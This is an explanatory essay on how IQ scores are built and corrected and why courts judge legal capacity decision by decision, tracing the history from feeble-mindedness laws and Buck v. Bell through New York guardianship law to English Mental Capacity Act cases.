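# Why Measured Intelligence Does Not Determine Legal Capacity

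## What an intelligence score measures and what legal capacity means

Legal capacity is the law's recognition that a person holds rights and can exercise them by their own acts, for instance by signing a contract, refusing medical treatment or marrying. An intelligence quotient (IQ) score shows how a person performed on a test relative to others of the same age. Legislators and judges have at times used scores to decide who has capacity, and an IQ of 70 still matters in American death penalty cases. In most everyday matters, courts now start by presuming that an adult has capacity. According to the Irish Law Reform Commission's *Vulnerable Adults and the Law* (2005), a consultation paper on adults who have difficulty making decisions, anyone who disputes this presumption must prove their case on the balance of probabilities.

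A low intelligence score does not remove a person's right to decide. We need to know what a score measures and what lawyers mean by capacity to understand what does remove that right, and whether the answer would change if the gap in intelligence were far wider than any gap between two people, as the gap between people and future machines may be.

### A rank among people of the same age

The publisher of an IQ test first gives it to a standardisation sample, a group that represents the population at every age the test covers. It then sets average performance at each age to 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread around that average, to 15. Scores follow a bell curve closely enough that about 2.3% of people fall below 70, two standard deviations under the average. The intelligence researcher James Flynn (2009), in *The WAIS-III and WAIS-IV*, stressed that this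 is a matter of definition, since nobody would trust a score of 70 if it stopped marking off roughly that share of the population.

A score is therefore a rank written as a number, not an amount of intelligence the way height is an amount of length. The scale has no true zero, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. Ranges of equal width also contain very different numbers of people. About 34% of the population scores between 85 and 100, but only about 14% scores between 70 and 85. Low on the scale, a small change in a legal cutoff has a large effect. Raising it from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the share of people who score below it, to 4.8%.

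IQ tests are based on little data about people with very low or very high scores. The Wechsler tests are the most popular IQ tests in the world, and the newest adult version, the WAIS-5, was standardised on 2,020 people, with 180 in each age band up to 69, according to Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*. About four people in a band of 180 would score below 70, and the best performer among all 2,020 would score somewhere around 150. Everyone in the sample is human, and the scale has no score for a machine far more intelligent than all of them.

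### How a score can change while the person stays the same

Because a score compares a person with a sample, it depends on when the publisher tested that sample. Through the twentieth century each generation did better on IQ tests than the one before, by about three points a decade in the United States. Researchers call this the Flynn effect. People who take a test with old norms therefore get inflated scores. Researchers measure the inflation by giving the same people an older and a newer test and dividing the difference in scores by the years between the two standardisations. Flynn averaged 14 such comparisons and got 0.311 points a year. Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.117 to a gain of 0.917. The extremes all came from pairs of tests standardised seven or fewer years apart, where an error of a point or two distorts the yearly rate most.

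Flynn imagined identical twins, aged 11 in 1975, who later face execution. One takes a new Wechsler children's test with norms from 1972 and scores 67. The other takes the previous edition, which his school still uses, with norms from 1947–48, and scores 74.35. Under a cutoff of 70, only the first twin would be spared. Flynn proposed subtracting 0.3 points for every year between the norming and the test. This lowers the first score by 0.9 points and the second by 8.25, so both twins score 66.1.

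*Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* reports that Tomoe Kanaya and colleagues found that children one standard deviation below the mean scored about five points lower when they moved to the next edition of the test, and that diagnoses of intellectual disability rose. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* describes a wider cycle in American schools, in which disability placements fell towards the end of a test's use and rose again when a harder version replaced it.

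Flynn doubted that rising scores meant rising intelligence. By his figures, an American who scores 70 today would have been average in 1909. If intelligence had really risen all the way down the scale, he argued, only people who now score below 40 would strike clinicians as disabled, which is far from the case. He also compared scores on the Wechsler test with those on the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, which measure how well people cope with everyday life. Between 1989 and 2002, American schoolchildren gained over four points on the Wechsler and, at best, nothing on the Vineland. This is only one comparison over 13 years, but it matters for the law because the children's intelligence scores rose while they managed daily life no better.

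The size of the correction has since become less certain. Winter and colleagues cite guidance from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) that recommends subtracting 0.3 points a year, or three points a decade, when a test's norms are old. But the scores of 186 people who took both the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5 implied a Flynn effect of only 1.2 points a decade, as did those of a separate group of 98 sixteen-year-olds. Suppose a woman scored 74 on the WAIS-IV in 2024, when its norms were about 16 years old. Her corrected score would be 69.2 at three points a decade and 72.1 at 1.2 points.

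Those samples are small, and the pandemic fell between the two normings. A much larger study, of more than 10,000 adolescents, found that scores above 130 rose by about 3.5 points a decade while scores below 70 fell by 4.9. The study used only a short reasoning test, but if its findings are correct, a uniform correction is least reliable at the low scores where courts apply it.

### The error in a single score

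Even with fresh norms, a person who took the same test many times would not get the same result each time. Psychologists treat a score as the sum of a true score, meaning the average the person would get over many repetitions, and a random error. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. One minus reliability is the share that comes from error, and its square root, multiplied by the standard deviation, converts that share back into IQ points. The result is the standard error of measurement, for which *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* has the usual formula:

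standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

For a test with a reliability of 0.96, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √(1 − 0.96), or 3 points. Psychologists use this error to calculate a confidence interval, which is a range around the score within which they estimate the true score lies. The 68% interval extends one standard error either side of the score, so for a score of 72 it runs from 69 to 75. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.9 points, either side and runs from about 66 to 78.

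Joseph Smith, the man on death row in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hamm, Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections v. Smith* (2026), scored 72 on an intelligence test in 1998. The examiner gave a range of 69 to 75 and put him at the 3rd percentile.

The width of the interval depends on which reliability goes into the formula. Winter and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.97 for the WAIS-5, but 0.93 for 201 people who took the test twice, about a month apart.

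| Reliability | Standard error | 68% interval around 72 | 95% interval around 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 (WAIS-5, average across ages) | 2.6 | 69.4 to 74.6 | 66.9 to 77.1 |
| 0.96 (worked example) | 3.0 | 69.0 to 75.0 | 66.1 to 77.9 |
| 0.93 (WAIS-5, same people retested) | 4.0 | 68.0 to 76.0 | 64.2 to 79.8 |

All these intervals include 70, so a score of 72 cannot show whether the person belongs above or below 70. For slightly higher scores, the result depends on which interval is used. With an error of 3 points, the 68% interval for a score of 74 (71 to 77) lies entirely above 70, but the 95% interval (68 to 80) includes it. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in Smith's case, complained that the Court, in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), had told judges to use an interval without telling them which one.

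### Intellectual disability is a diagnosis in three parts

Clinicians need more than a low intelligence score to diagnose intellectual disability. AAIDD's *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability* requires significant limits in both intellectual and adaptive functioning that began before age 22. AAIDD treats a score of around 70, or as high as 75, as a sign of a significant limit in intellectual functioning. Adaptive functioning is how well a person manages the demands of daily life. It covers conceptual skills such as handling money and telling the time, social skills such as following rules and noticing when someone is taking advantage of them, and practical skills such as personal care, travel and holding a job.

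Alabama's courts use an age limit of 18, whereas the American Psychiatric Association links the figure of 22 to research on brain development that continues into the twenties. The requirement of adaptive limits does more than the age limit to separate the diagnosis from the test. A man who scores 68 but keeps a job and runs his own household may not meet the definition, while someone who scores 74 and cannot cope without constant help may well meet it. In her opinion in Smith's case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual to the effect that IQ scores are insufficient as the sole criterion.

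A diagnosis of intellectual disability also does not show what a person can decide. The Law Reform Commission noted that some adults with an intellectual disability live independently and make important decisions for themselves, while others depend on intensive care. It added that how much practice they have had at making decisions may partly explain the difference.

### Standing, agency and mental capacity

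The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the UN disability convention, divides legal capacity into standing and agency in *General comment No. 1* (2014). Legal standing is the ability to hold rights and duties, which a person relies on when applying for a passport. Legal agency is the power to act on those rights in ways that other people and the courts must recognise, as when an owner sells a house. The Committee observes that states deny agency to people with disabilities far more often than standing. For example, the law may let a man own property but disregard his decision to sell it.

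Mental capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision. It varies between people, and the same person may have it for some decisions but not others. The Law Reform Commission gives the example of an adult who can buy groceries but cannot understand what a bank loan involves.

The English case *Re Beaney* shows how the concepts connect. A woman with advanced dementia signed a deed giving her house to her daughter. Nobody doubted that the house was hers to give, so her standing was intact. The judge found that she had not understood she was making an outright gift and therefore lacked the mental capacity for that transaction, so he did not treat her signature as a valid exercise of agency. He added that the understanding a person needs depends on the transaction. It is always high for a will, but varies with the circumstances for a gift or contract. Because the standard varies,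 a court cannot determine whether someone meets it from a single score for general intelligence.

### Three ways to judge one refusal

Lawyers distinguish three approaches to deciding whether someone has capacity. The status approach is based on whether the person belongs to a group, such as people with a particular diagnosis or a score below a cutoff. The outcome approach is based on whether the person's choice seems sensible to others. Under the functional approach, an assessor asks whether the person can understand, weigh and communicate the decision in question.

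*Re C*, another English case, allows a direct comparison. C was 68, had paranoid schizophrenia and was serving a prison sentence when he developed gangrene in a foot. His surgeon thought C would probably die soon unless his leg was amputated below the knee. C replied that he would rather die with two feet than live with one.

A judge who followed the status approach would decide that C could not refuse the amputation simply because he has schizophrenia. The outcome approach leads to the same result because most people would give up a foot to stay alive. Under that approach, C would have been judged capable if he had agreed to the amputation, however little he understood of it.

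Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it. C had delusions, including that he was a doctor, but he accepted that he might die if he kept the leg. Thorpe concluded that nobody had shown C to lack a sufficient understanding of the operation, and he barred the hospital from amputating without C's consent. The surgeon certainly understood gangrene better than C did, but the test does not compare the patient with anyone else, so neither greater knowledge nor greater intelligence would have given the surgeon a right to decide.

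The same analysis would apply if C had a low test score instead of a diagnosis. Suppose Flynn's twins, now adults, both refuse the same operation. A hospital that used a cutoff score of 70 would override one twin's refusal and accept the other's because their schools had used different editions of a test. A doctor who asked each twin what would happen without surgery would have reason to treat them differently only if their answers differed.

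The functional approach, which the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended and Parliament adopted in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, is now the most widely accepted of the three, but its boundaries are less clear than the labels suggest. Sam Boyle's *Is the Wisdom of a Person’s Decision Relevant to Their Capacity* shows that English and Australian judges agree that a bad choice can never prove incapacity, but disagree about whether it is relevant at all. In 1992 Lord Donaldson wrote that an unusual choice could "tip the balance" where there were other grounds for doubt. In 2015 Mr Justice MacDonald held that the outcome was not relevant. Boyle agrees with Donaldson, and argues that assessors cannot wholly avoid value judgements when they decide whether someone has weighed a matter properly. His argument about value judgements is persuasive, because assessors rarely have reason to doubt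 the capacity of a patient who agrees with the doctor.

Status also still matters sometimes. The Law Reform Commission preferred a "predominantly" functional approach because reassessing someone for every decision may be pointless when they are in a coma or have very advanced dementia.

The UN Committee rejects all three approaches. It argues that the functional approach discriminates in practice against people with disabilities, presumes that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind, and denies a basic right to anyone who fails the assessment. The Committee reads the convention as requiring states to offer such people support in making decisions, and as forbidding states from denying those decisions legal effect because the person lacks mental capacity.

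## Feeble-mindedness laws: when a test score fixed legal status

For centuries English courts decided without a test score who was an "idiot", the legal term for a person who had lacked understanding since birth. The decision mattered largely because the Crown took custody of an idiot's land and kept whatever income was left after paying for his upkeep. Anthony Fitzherbert, a sixteenth-century judge, wrote that an idiot could not count twenty pence, say who his father or mother was, or tell his own age, and that anyone able to learn to read was not an idiot. In criminal cases judges asked whether the accused could tell good from evil, a rule that Justice Clarence Thomas cited in his dissent when the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal in Joseph Smith's case.

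Doctors later found the counting test a poor guide. *Law and Mental Competency in Late Medieval England* (Buhrer, 2014) describes the objections of a physician named Elliotson, whose patients could often count past twenty "notwithstanding what the law says", while other people never learned to calculate. But the tasks were only evidence of whether a person had enough reason to see what was to his advantage, which is close to what an assessor asks under the functional approach. The consequences of failing were much harsher, since the person lost control of everything he owned, usually for life.

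### From a school test to a legal grade

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in 1905 for a limited purpose. The education ministry wanted to find children who needed special teaching. By 1908 Binet and Simon had grouped their tasks by the age at which most children could do them. A child who managed the tasks for nine-year-olds but not those for ten-year-olds had a mental age of nine, whatever the child's real age. Binet thought that children who needed special teaching could improve with it, and he objected to people treating intelligence as a fixed quantity.

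Henry Goddard, who ran research at a New Jersey institution for people with intellectual disabilities, brought the test to the United States. In 1910 he proposed classifying adults with a mental age of two or less as idiots, those from three to seven as imbeciles, and those from eight to twelve as "morons", a word he coined from the Greek for foolish. The "moron" category mattered most for the law because people in it looked and spoke like anyone else. Neighbours and jurors might see nothing wrong with them, so the tester's opinion decided the case.

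Mental age is a misleading measure for adults. Performance on these tasks stops rising in the mid-teens, but a woman of 30 with a mental age of nine has had two more decades than a nine-year-old to learn to work, shop and deal with people. Goddard's top grade, "moron", also took in far too many people. During the First World War, US Army psychologists put the average mental age of white recruits at about 13, which made nearly half of them morons on his scale. In 1928 Goddard conceded that only a small share of the people who tested at twelve could not manage their own affairs.

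### Laws without a number

Britain's main law on feeble-mindedness, the *Mental Deficiency Act 1913*, defined four classes by how people behaved and what they could do, without using a test score. Idiots could not guard themselves against common physical dangers. Imbeciles could not manage themselves or their affairs. Feeble-minded people needed "care, supervision, and control" for their own protection or that of others. Moral imbeciles had a permanent mental defect together with criminal tendencies that punishment had done little to curb. In every class the defect had to date from birth or an early age. The Virginia sterilisation statute that reached the Supreme Court in *Buck v. Bell* did not contain a test score either.

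An adult classed as feeble-minded could be sent to an institution or placed under a guardian only if one of a list of further circumstances also applied, such as a criminal conviction, no visible means of support, or receipt of poor relief while pregnant with an illegitimate child. A judicial authority made the order on a petition, normally with certificates from two doctors. A guardian had the powers of a father over a child under 14. The order lasted a year, after which the Board of Control, the supervising body, could renew it for another year and then for five years at a time.

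Parliament therefore started by asking what a person could do, but gave him a legal status based on the answer. A man who could not handle money came under a guardian who could also decide where he lived. Practical ability was also hard to judge in a single examination, so a quick test appealed to doctors and school officials. In London, the education authority's psychologist, Cyril Burt, set the cutoff for special schools at an IQ of about 70, largely because that matched the number of places the schools had. When Parliament amended the Act in 1927, it added a general definition of mental defectiveness as arrested or incomplete development, but still set no score. According to *Mental Defectiveness*, a 1928 article on the amendment, Parliament made the change mainly because the words "from birth or from an early age" had caused trouble for administrators.

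Virginia's legislators also defined feeble-mindedness by whether people could look after themselves and their affairs. Their 1924 statute allowed state institutions to sterilise inmates who had hereditary forms of insanity, feeble-mindedness or epilepsy. The institutions submitted inmates' mental ages as evidence in the process.

### Carrie Buck's mental age

Carrie Buck was 17 when her foster parents had her committed to the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded in 1924, the year she gave birth to a daughter, Vivian. Carrie later said that her foster mother's nephew had raped her. Her mother, Emma, was already an inmate at the Colony. The Colony used the Stanford revision of Binet's test and recorded a mental age of nine for Carrie and of seven years and eleven months for Emma, who was 52. Lewis Terman, the psychologist who wrote that revision, calculated IQ by dividing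 mental age by actual age, counting every adult as 16, and multiplying by 100. Carrie's IQ was about 56 by his method, and Emma's was about 49.

The state used these scores to argue that feeble-mindedness was hereditary. Its witnesses said that Emma had passed her condition to Carrie and Carrie had passed it to Vivian, so any further children would also be feeble-minded and live at public expense. Harry Laughlin, a eugenics campaigner who had never met the family, supported this in a written statement. The evidence about Vivian, who was not yet eight months old, was a social worker's remark that she looked "not quite normal".

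In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld the sterilisation order by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." On Goddard's scale Carrie was not an imbecile, and Emma fell into that category by one month of mental age. The Colony sterilised Carrie that October. American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people under similar laws.

Later evidence about Carrie does not fit her score. She had passed every school year until her foster family took her out in the sixth grade, and her last teacher rated her conduct and lessons "very good". After her release she married, worked and read the newspaper daily. Her daughter, Vivian, made her school's honour roll in 1931 and died of an intestinal illness the following year, aged eight. The legal historian Paul Lombardo, who met Carrie shortly before her death in 1983, documented that her lawyer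 was a former director of the Colony and had called no witnesses for her.

Even if Carrie's mental age of nine had been accurate, the judges could not have learned from it whether she understood the operation, and Virginia's statute did not require anyone to find out. The Colony could have gone ahead even if she had understood the operation completely and refused it.

### Moving the line from 85 to 70

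In 1959 the American Association on Mental Deficiency, the forerunner of AAIDD, set the IQ cutoff for what it called mental retardation at about 85, one standard deviation below the mean. The definition also required impaired adaptive behaviour, but schools often relied on the score alone. Critics pointed to children, many of them poor, Black or Hispanic, whom schools classified as retarded but who coped well at home. In 1973 the association lowered the cutoff to about 70, two standard deviations below the mean.

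Since 15.87% of people score below 85 and 2.28% below 70, lowering the cutoff from 85 to 70 meant that 13.59% of people no longer met the intellectual part of the definition. In the United States of 1973, with about 212 million inhabitants, that was nearly 29 million people, most of whom had never been diagnosed. They made up about six in seven of the people below the old cutoff, and their abilities had not changed. The 15-point change was also much larger than the few points by which new test norms can shift a person's score.

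Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in Smith's case before the U.S. Supreme Court, cited the association's 2002 manual as evidence that clinicians had consistently used an IQ cutoff for five decades. Clinicians did have a cutoff throughout that period, but for 14 of those years it was 15 points higher than the one Alabama now uses.

### New York's two guardianship statutes

A legislature that ties legal status to a diagnosis gives the people who define the diagnosis some control over whom the law covers. New York's legislature did this in 1969, when it enacted Article 17-A of the Surrogate's Court Procedure Act. At the time, the professional IQ cutoff for the diagnosis was still 85. The article's main aim was to let parents keep control of the affairs of adult children with intellectual disabilities. It is still in force, and New York is one of six states with a separate guardianship statute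 for people with developmental disabilities.

Under Article 17-A, two physicians, or a physician and a psychologist, certify that a person cannot manage their own affairs because of such a disability. The judge then decides whether a guardian would be in the person's best interests. New York's general guardianship statute, Article 81 of the Mental Hygiene Law, took effect in 1993 and starts from what the person cannot do. *Guardianship for People with Developmental Disabilities* (2024), a New York State Bar Association report, sets out the differences and calls for urgent reform of 17-A.

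| | Article 17-A | Article 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Certified intellectual or developmental disability | Functional limits that expose the person to harm |
| What the judge must find | A guardian would serve the person's best interests | Clear and convincing evidence that a guardian is necessary |
| Guardian's powers | All decisions | Only those the person needs someone else to exercise |
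| Lawyer for the person | No guarantee | Guaranteed |
| Hearing | At the judge's discretion | Required |
| Ending the guardianship | In most decisions, the person must prove the case for ending it | Whoever wants it to continue must prove the case |

A person with a developmental disability can come under either statute, and whoever files the petition chooses which. Families value 17-A because they can often use it without a lawyer, whereas Article 81 proceedings can be complicated and expensive. A family that cannot afford Article 81 may get no help at all, which is a good reason to keep the procedure simple but does not justify taking every decision away from someone who needs help with a few.

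Some judges have narrowed 17-A by interpretation. In *Matter of Dameris L.* (2012), a Manhattan judge held that guardianship must be the least restrictive way to protect the person, and that adequate support from family and friends rules it out. López Torres (2015), in *Matter of D.D.*, followed that reasoning in Brooklyn when a mother and brother sought guardianship of a 29-year-old man with Down syndrome. D.D. had an IQ of 54, close to the 56 that Terman's method gives for Carrie Buck, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. He worked as a busboy, travelled alone to familiar places and was saving for an engagement ring. His mother gave one example of poor medical judgement, which was that he had kept an ankle brace on for too long. She also opposed his ever marrying. The judge refused the petition and wrote that marriage, a home and perhaps children were his choices to make.

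López Torres (2018), in *Matter of Eli T.*, reached the same result for a 22-year-old with Down syndrome and an IQ of 64. Eli took buses alone to a volunteer job, read at a fourth- to sixth-grade level and planned to vote. When López Torres asked why else his parents wanted guardianship, his mother answered, "I don't see the down side to it." López Torres complained that the professionals' certificates were generally boilerplate forms with preprinted conclusions to tick, and contained little useful information about what a person could do. She held that the legal question was whether Eli had the capacity to make decisions, not whether his parents could make better ones.

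Both men scored well below 70, so a judge who applied a cutoff would have given each a guardian. But these are trial-court decisions, two of them by the same judge, and judges in other counties can still apply 17-A as the legislature wrote it.

Attempts to change the statute have so far failed. In 2013 a state cabinet on disability policy concluded that 17-A discriminated against people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, and recommended rewriting it to match Article 81. The legislature passed none of the bills that followed in 2015 and 2016. Four individuals and the advocacy organisation Disability Rights New York sued in 2024. In *J.M. v New York State* (Pritzker, 2026), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims against the state court system without deciding whether 17-A is lawful. The organisation had not shown any injury of its own. The individuals' disability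 discrimination claims came too late, because the three-year limit ran from the start of their guardianships, in 2001, 2007 and 2011. That limit is hard to meet for people who have just lost the legal power to run their own affairs.

A reform bill now before the legislature, the New York State Assembly's *A. 8301*, would still require proof of a developmental disability or brain injury. But a judge could appoint a guardian only if necessary, in the least restrictive manner and after considering the person's functional abilities. The person would also get a court-appointed lawyer, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *A08301* (2026). The bill went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee on 20 May 2026, and the bill tracker PRIA's *NY A8301* (2025) lists no later action. A separate Senate bill would allow school psychologists to help certify the diagnosis. It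 has been back in committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07279* (2025).

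## The Mental Capacity Act: capacity judged one decision at a time

A New York judge can let a guardian make all of a person's decisions. In England and Wales in the late 1980s, by contrast, nobody, not even a judge, had a procedure for making a medical decision on behalf of an adult who could not make it. The gap became widely known in 1989 through *Re F*, a case about whether doctors could sterilise a woman of 36. According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on English consent cases, she had the mental capacity of a child of four or five. The House of Lords allowed the operation. Judges were still hearing about mental age in a sterilisation case 62 years after *Buck v. Bell*, but they now had to find that the operation was in the woman's own interests, whereas Virginia had relied on what Carrie Buck's future children might cost the public.

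The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, took up the subject that year. On its project page, *Mental Incapacity*, it cites complaints that the existing mechanisms were "complicated, inflexible and piecemeal". After four consultation papers, the Commission published its final report, *Mental incapacity* (1995).

### Why the Law Commission rejected status and outcome

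The Commission wanted people to make for themselves every decision they were able to make. The status approach defeats that aim because it judges a person's capacity for every decision by their membership of a group. At the time, a person whose property was under the control of the Court of Protection could lose the power to make contracts, even ones he understood perfectly well.

Many people who answered the Commission's consultation said that doctors already used the outcome approach, treating patients as capable if they accepted the recommended treatment and incapable if they refused it. The Commission thought that this punished individuality and made people conform at the expense of their autonomy. It also makes asking for consent pointless, because the doctor will accept only one answer.

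The Commission therefore chose a functional test. According to Benbow and Jones's 1996 summary for psychiatrists, which shares the report's title, the Commission recommended presuming capacity and settling disputes on the balance of probabilities. A person would lack capacity if "unable by reason of mental disability to make a decision", or unable to communicate one. The Commission also proposed that nobody should be able to consent to marriage, divorce or sexual relations for another person.

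According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a minister confirmed on 25 June 1996 that the government did not intend to legislate on the proposals in their current form. Parliament passed the Mental Capacity Act nine years later, and its test of capacity came fully into force in October 2007.

### What *Re C* contributed

Mr Justice Thorpe decided *Re C* in October 1993, while the Commission was still working on its report. C had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. According to The Independent's law report, *Patient can refuse treatment* (1993), doctors first put his chance of surviving without amputation at no better than 15%, while the amputation itself carried a 15% risk of death. On those figures, refusing cut his chance of survival from about 85% to at most 15%. C agreed to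 a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and it worked. He went to court because the hospital would not promise never to amputate.

C's own psychiatrist was certain that he could not decide, while an outside expert thought that his illness had reduced his capacity but not by enough to take the decision away from him. Thorpe preferred the outside expert's view, partly because nobody had told C's psychiatrist how much the danger had decreased after the smaller operation. He thought that her belief that C would soon die had influenced her view of whether he could decide. A doctor who is sincerely trying to assess a patient's understanding can slip into the outcome approach in this way.

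Thorpe ruled for C even though schizophrenia had impaired his general capacity, which was unusual. *The Right to Choose* notes that in every comparable case from *Re F* onwards, judges had found enough evidence to overturn the presumption of capacity. One of those cases, *Re T* (1992), concerned a young woman with apparently normal intelligence and no mental illness. She had signed a form refusing a blood transfusion, but the Court of Appeal held her refusal ineffective, mainly because her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, had unduly influenced her. Within about a year, English judges had set aside the refusal of a woman without any impairment and upheld that of a man with chronic delusions.

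Parliament later kept most of Thorpe's test but dropped his separate stage for belief. A delusion can still affect capacity, because a patient who thinks his doctors are lying may be unable to use what they tell him.

### The Act, step by step

Suppose a woman with a learning disability and an IQ of 60 has an infected tooth. Her dentist recommends taking it out under general anaesthetic, and she refuses.

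Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the dentist must assume that she can decide unless he has evidence that she more likely than not cannot. He also cannot treat her as unable to decide until he has tried all practicable ways of helping her, such as showing her the X-ray, using short sentences, or asking her to come back with a sister she trusts.

The Act also bars the dentist from concluding that she lacks capacity merely because he thinks her refusal unwise, or merely because of her age, her appearance, or a condition that might lead people to make unjustified assumptions about her. He should regard her IQ score as such a condition. The word "merely" means that a strange choice or a diagnosis can be a reason to look more closely, but he still has to find out what she can do.

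He then considers the four abilities listed in section 3 of the Act. If she lacks any one of them, she is unable to decide.

- **Understand.** She needs to grasp the information relevant to the decision, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of having the tooth out, keeping it, or putting off the choice. If she can follow an explanation in simple language or pictures, that is enough.
- **Retain.** She has to hold on to the information while she decides. It does not matter if she has forgotten it a week later.
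- **Use or weigh.** She has to be able to bring the information to bear on her choice. If she says that the infection could spread but that the anaesthetic frightens her more, she is weighing it, whatever the dentist thinks of the result.
- **Communicate.** She can do this by talking, signing or any other means.

Failing one of these tests is not enough for her to lack capacity in law. Under section 2, an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain must also cause her inability to decide. The impairment can be temporary, so concussion or drunkenness could qualify. But if she cannot weigh the matter only because her brother has threatened her, she does not lack capacity under the Act, and a court would need other powers to help her.

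If the dentist shows that she lacks capacity, he has shown it only for this decision at this time. Everyone must still presume that she can choose where to live or whom to marry. Whoever makes this decision for her must act in her best interests rather than automatically follow the dentist's preference. They must consider her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and whether a less restrictive option would do.

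A case similar to C's shows how much these later steps can matter. Mr B, aged 73, also had paranoid schizophrenia and refused to have a foot amputated, although doctors believed he would otherwise die, possibly within days. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) reports that he heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that Mr B's illness deprived him of the capacity to make this decision, although C, with the same diagnosis, had retained his capacity. Jackson still declined to authorise the amputation because he gave great weight to what Mr B wanted.

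### The order of questions in *JB*

For years the Code of Practice, the official guidance on the Act, told assessors to look for an impairment first and then examine the person's abilities. An assessor who follows that order already has a diagnosis in mind when the person starts to explain a choice, and may mistake ordinary confusion for a symptom.

In *A Local Authority v JB*, the UK Supreme Court (2021) considered what an autistic man had to understand in order to have capacity to engage in sexual relations. According to the experts, JB knew how sex works and that it can lead to pregnancy and disease, but his understanding of consent was lacking. Lord Stephens, who gave the judgment, used the case to put the questions in order. Mental Capacity Law and Policy, a website about this area of law, quotes him at length. His method has four steps:

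1. Define the decision that the person faces.
2. Work out what information is relevant to it, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences.
3. Ask whether the person is unable to decide, using the four abilities.
4. Only if the answer is yes, ask whether an impairment of the mind or brain clearly causes the inability.

The first step largely settled JB's case. The trial judge had defined the decision as whether to *consent* to sex, and held that JB did not need to understand that a partner must consent too. She reasoned that nobody tests other adults in advance on whether they will respect a partner's refusal, since the criminal courts deal with offences afterwards. The Court of Appeal redefined the decision as whether to *engage in* sex, because JB wanted to approach women himself, not just respond to proposals. Stephens agreed. Under that definition a partner's consent is plainly relevant,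 and he held that foreseeable harm to others counts as well as harm to JB.

Stephens also said that a court must not expect people with impairments to foresee more consequences than people with full capacity do, or to analyse them in more detail. JB had to understand that the other person must be able to consent and must in fact consent throughout, but he did not have to learn the legal rules about proving consent.

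The ruling could still affect JB severely. Under the Act, nobody can consent to sex on another person's behalf, so a man who lacks this capacity cannot lawfully have a sexual relationship. The trial judge's worry about equal treatment was therefore reasonable. But her test would have left JB free to approach women without understanding that they could refuse, and the experts had warned of danger both to women and to him. I would not call the added requirement high, since everyone who has sex needs to meet it.

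### What an IQ score does in court

In *D Borough Council v AB* (2011), Mr Justice Mostyn applied the same test to a 41-year-old man with a moderate learning disability and a recorded IQ of 48. AB was in a relationship with another man who used the same care service, and nobody suggested that either was exploiting the other. The local authority asked the court to declare that AB could not consent to sex.

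According to *D Borough Council v AB*, a summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the expert witness listed six things that AB needed to understand. Mostyn cut the list to three: the mechanics of sex, the health risks (including infections), and the chance of pregnancy. The last applies only to sex between a man and a woman, so AB had to understand only the first two. He clearly knew the mechanics, but he failed on the health risks because he believed that sex could give you spots or measles.

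AB, who had an IQ of 48, lacked only one piece of the knowledge he needed to have capacity. His answer about measles showed what he needed to be taught, which his IQ score could not have shown. Mostyn refused to make a final order and told the local authority to provide sex education, although the expert feared that lessons would confuse and upset AB. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AB* adds that the judge set a review for nine months later.

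A short list does not always give people more freedom. Victoria Butler-Cole, a barrister who commented on the case, pointed out that judges have some discretion over how much a person must know about infections. A judge who fears that one partner is abusive may be tempted to fail the person on the general test, and so rule out every other partner too.

H, a woman of 29 with atypical autism and mild learning difficulties, had an IQ of 64. Men had exploited her sexually, and one was convicted of trying to rape her. UK Human Rights Blog's *Court bans autistic woman from having sex* (2012) describes how Mr Justice Hedley assessed her abilities. He was reluctant to find that she failed on memory, since she could retain basic information if it was explained patiently and repeated. But he found that she could not use what she knew about health risks when she had to make a decision, and he declared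 that she lacked capacity. She then lived under one-to-one supervision and could not go out without it, even to her part-time job.

Hedley's finding is harder to check than Mostyn's. A man's mistake about measles is obvious, but a woman's history of harmful encounters could mean either that she cannot apply what she knows or that she applies it and chooses badly. Assessors who do not separate these explanations may return to the outcome approach when they assess whether a person can use or weigh information.

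A different judge reached the opposite result for someone with similar diagnoses. In *A Local Authority v TZ* (2013), Mr Justice Baker considered a young gay man with atypical autism and a mild learning disability. Clinicians normally diagnose a learning disability only in people who score below about 70 on IQ tests. Baker reasoned that most people deciding whether to have sex weigh the health risks against pleasure and closeness rather than making an abstract calculation, and he found that TZ could do the same.

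High intelligence does not guarantee capacity either. The woman in *Re E* (2012) was a 32-year-old former medical student with severe anorexia who was refusing food and close to death. She could understand and remember what would happen, and explain her wishes. Mr Justice Peter Jackson, who later decided Mr B's case, found that her fear of gaining weight overpowered every other thought, so she could not weigh the reasons for eating. He ruled that doctors could feed her by force. He also acknowledged the problem that, for patients like E, refusing to eat becomes the evidence that they cannot decide about eating.

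| Person | Score or diagnosis | Decision | Judge's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Paranoid schizophrenia | Amputation | Had capacity |
| Mr B | Paranoid schizophrenia | Amputation | Lacked capacity because of his illness |
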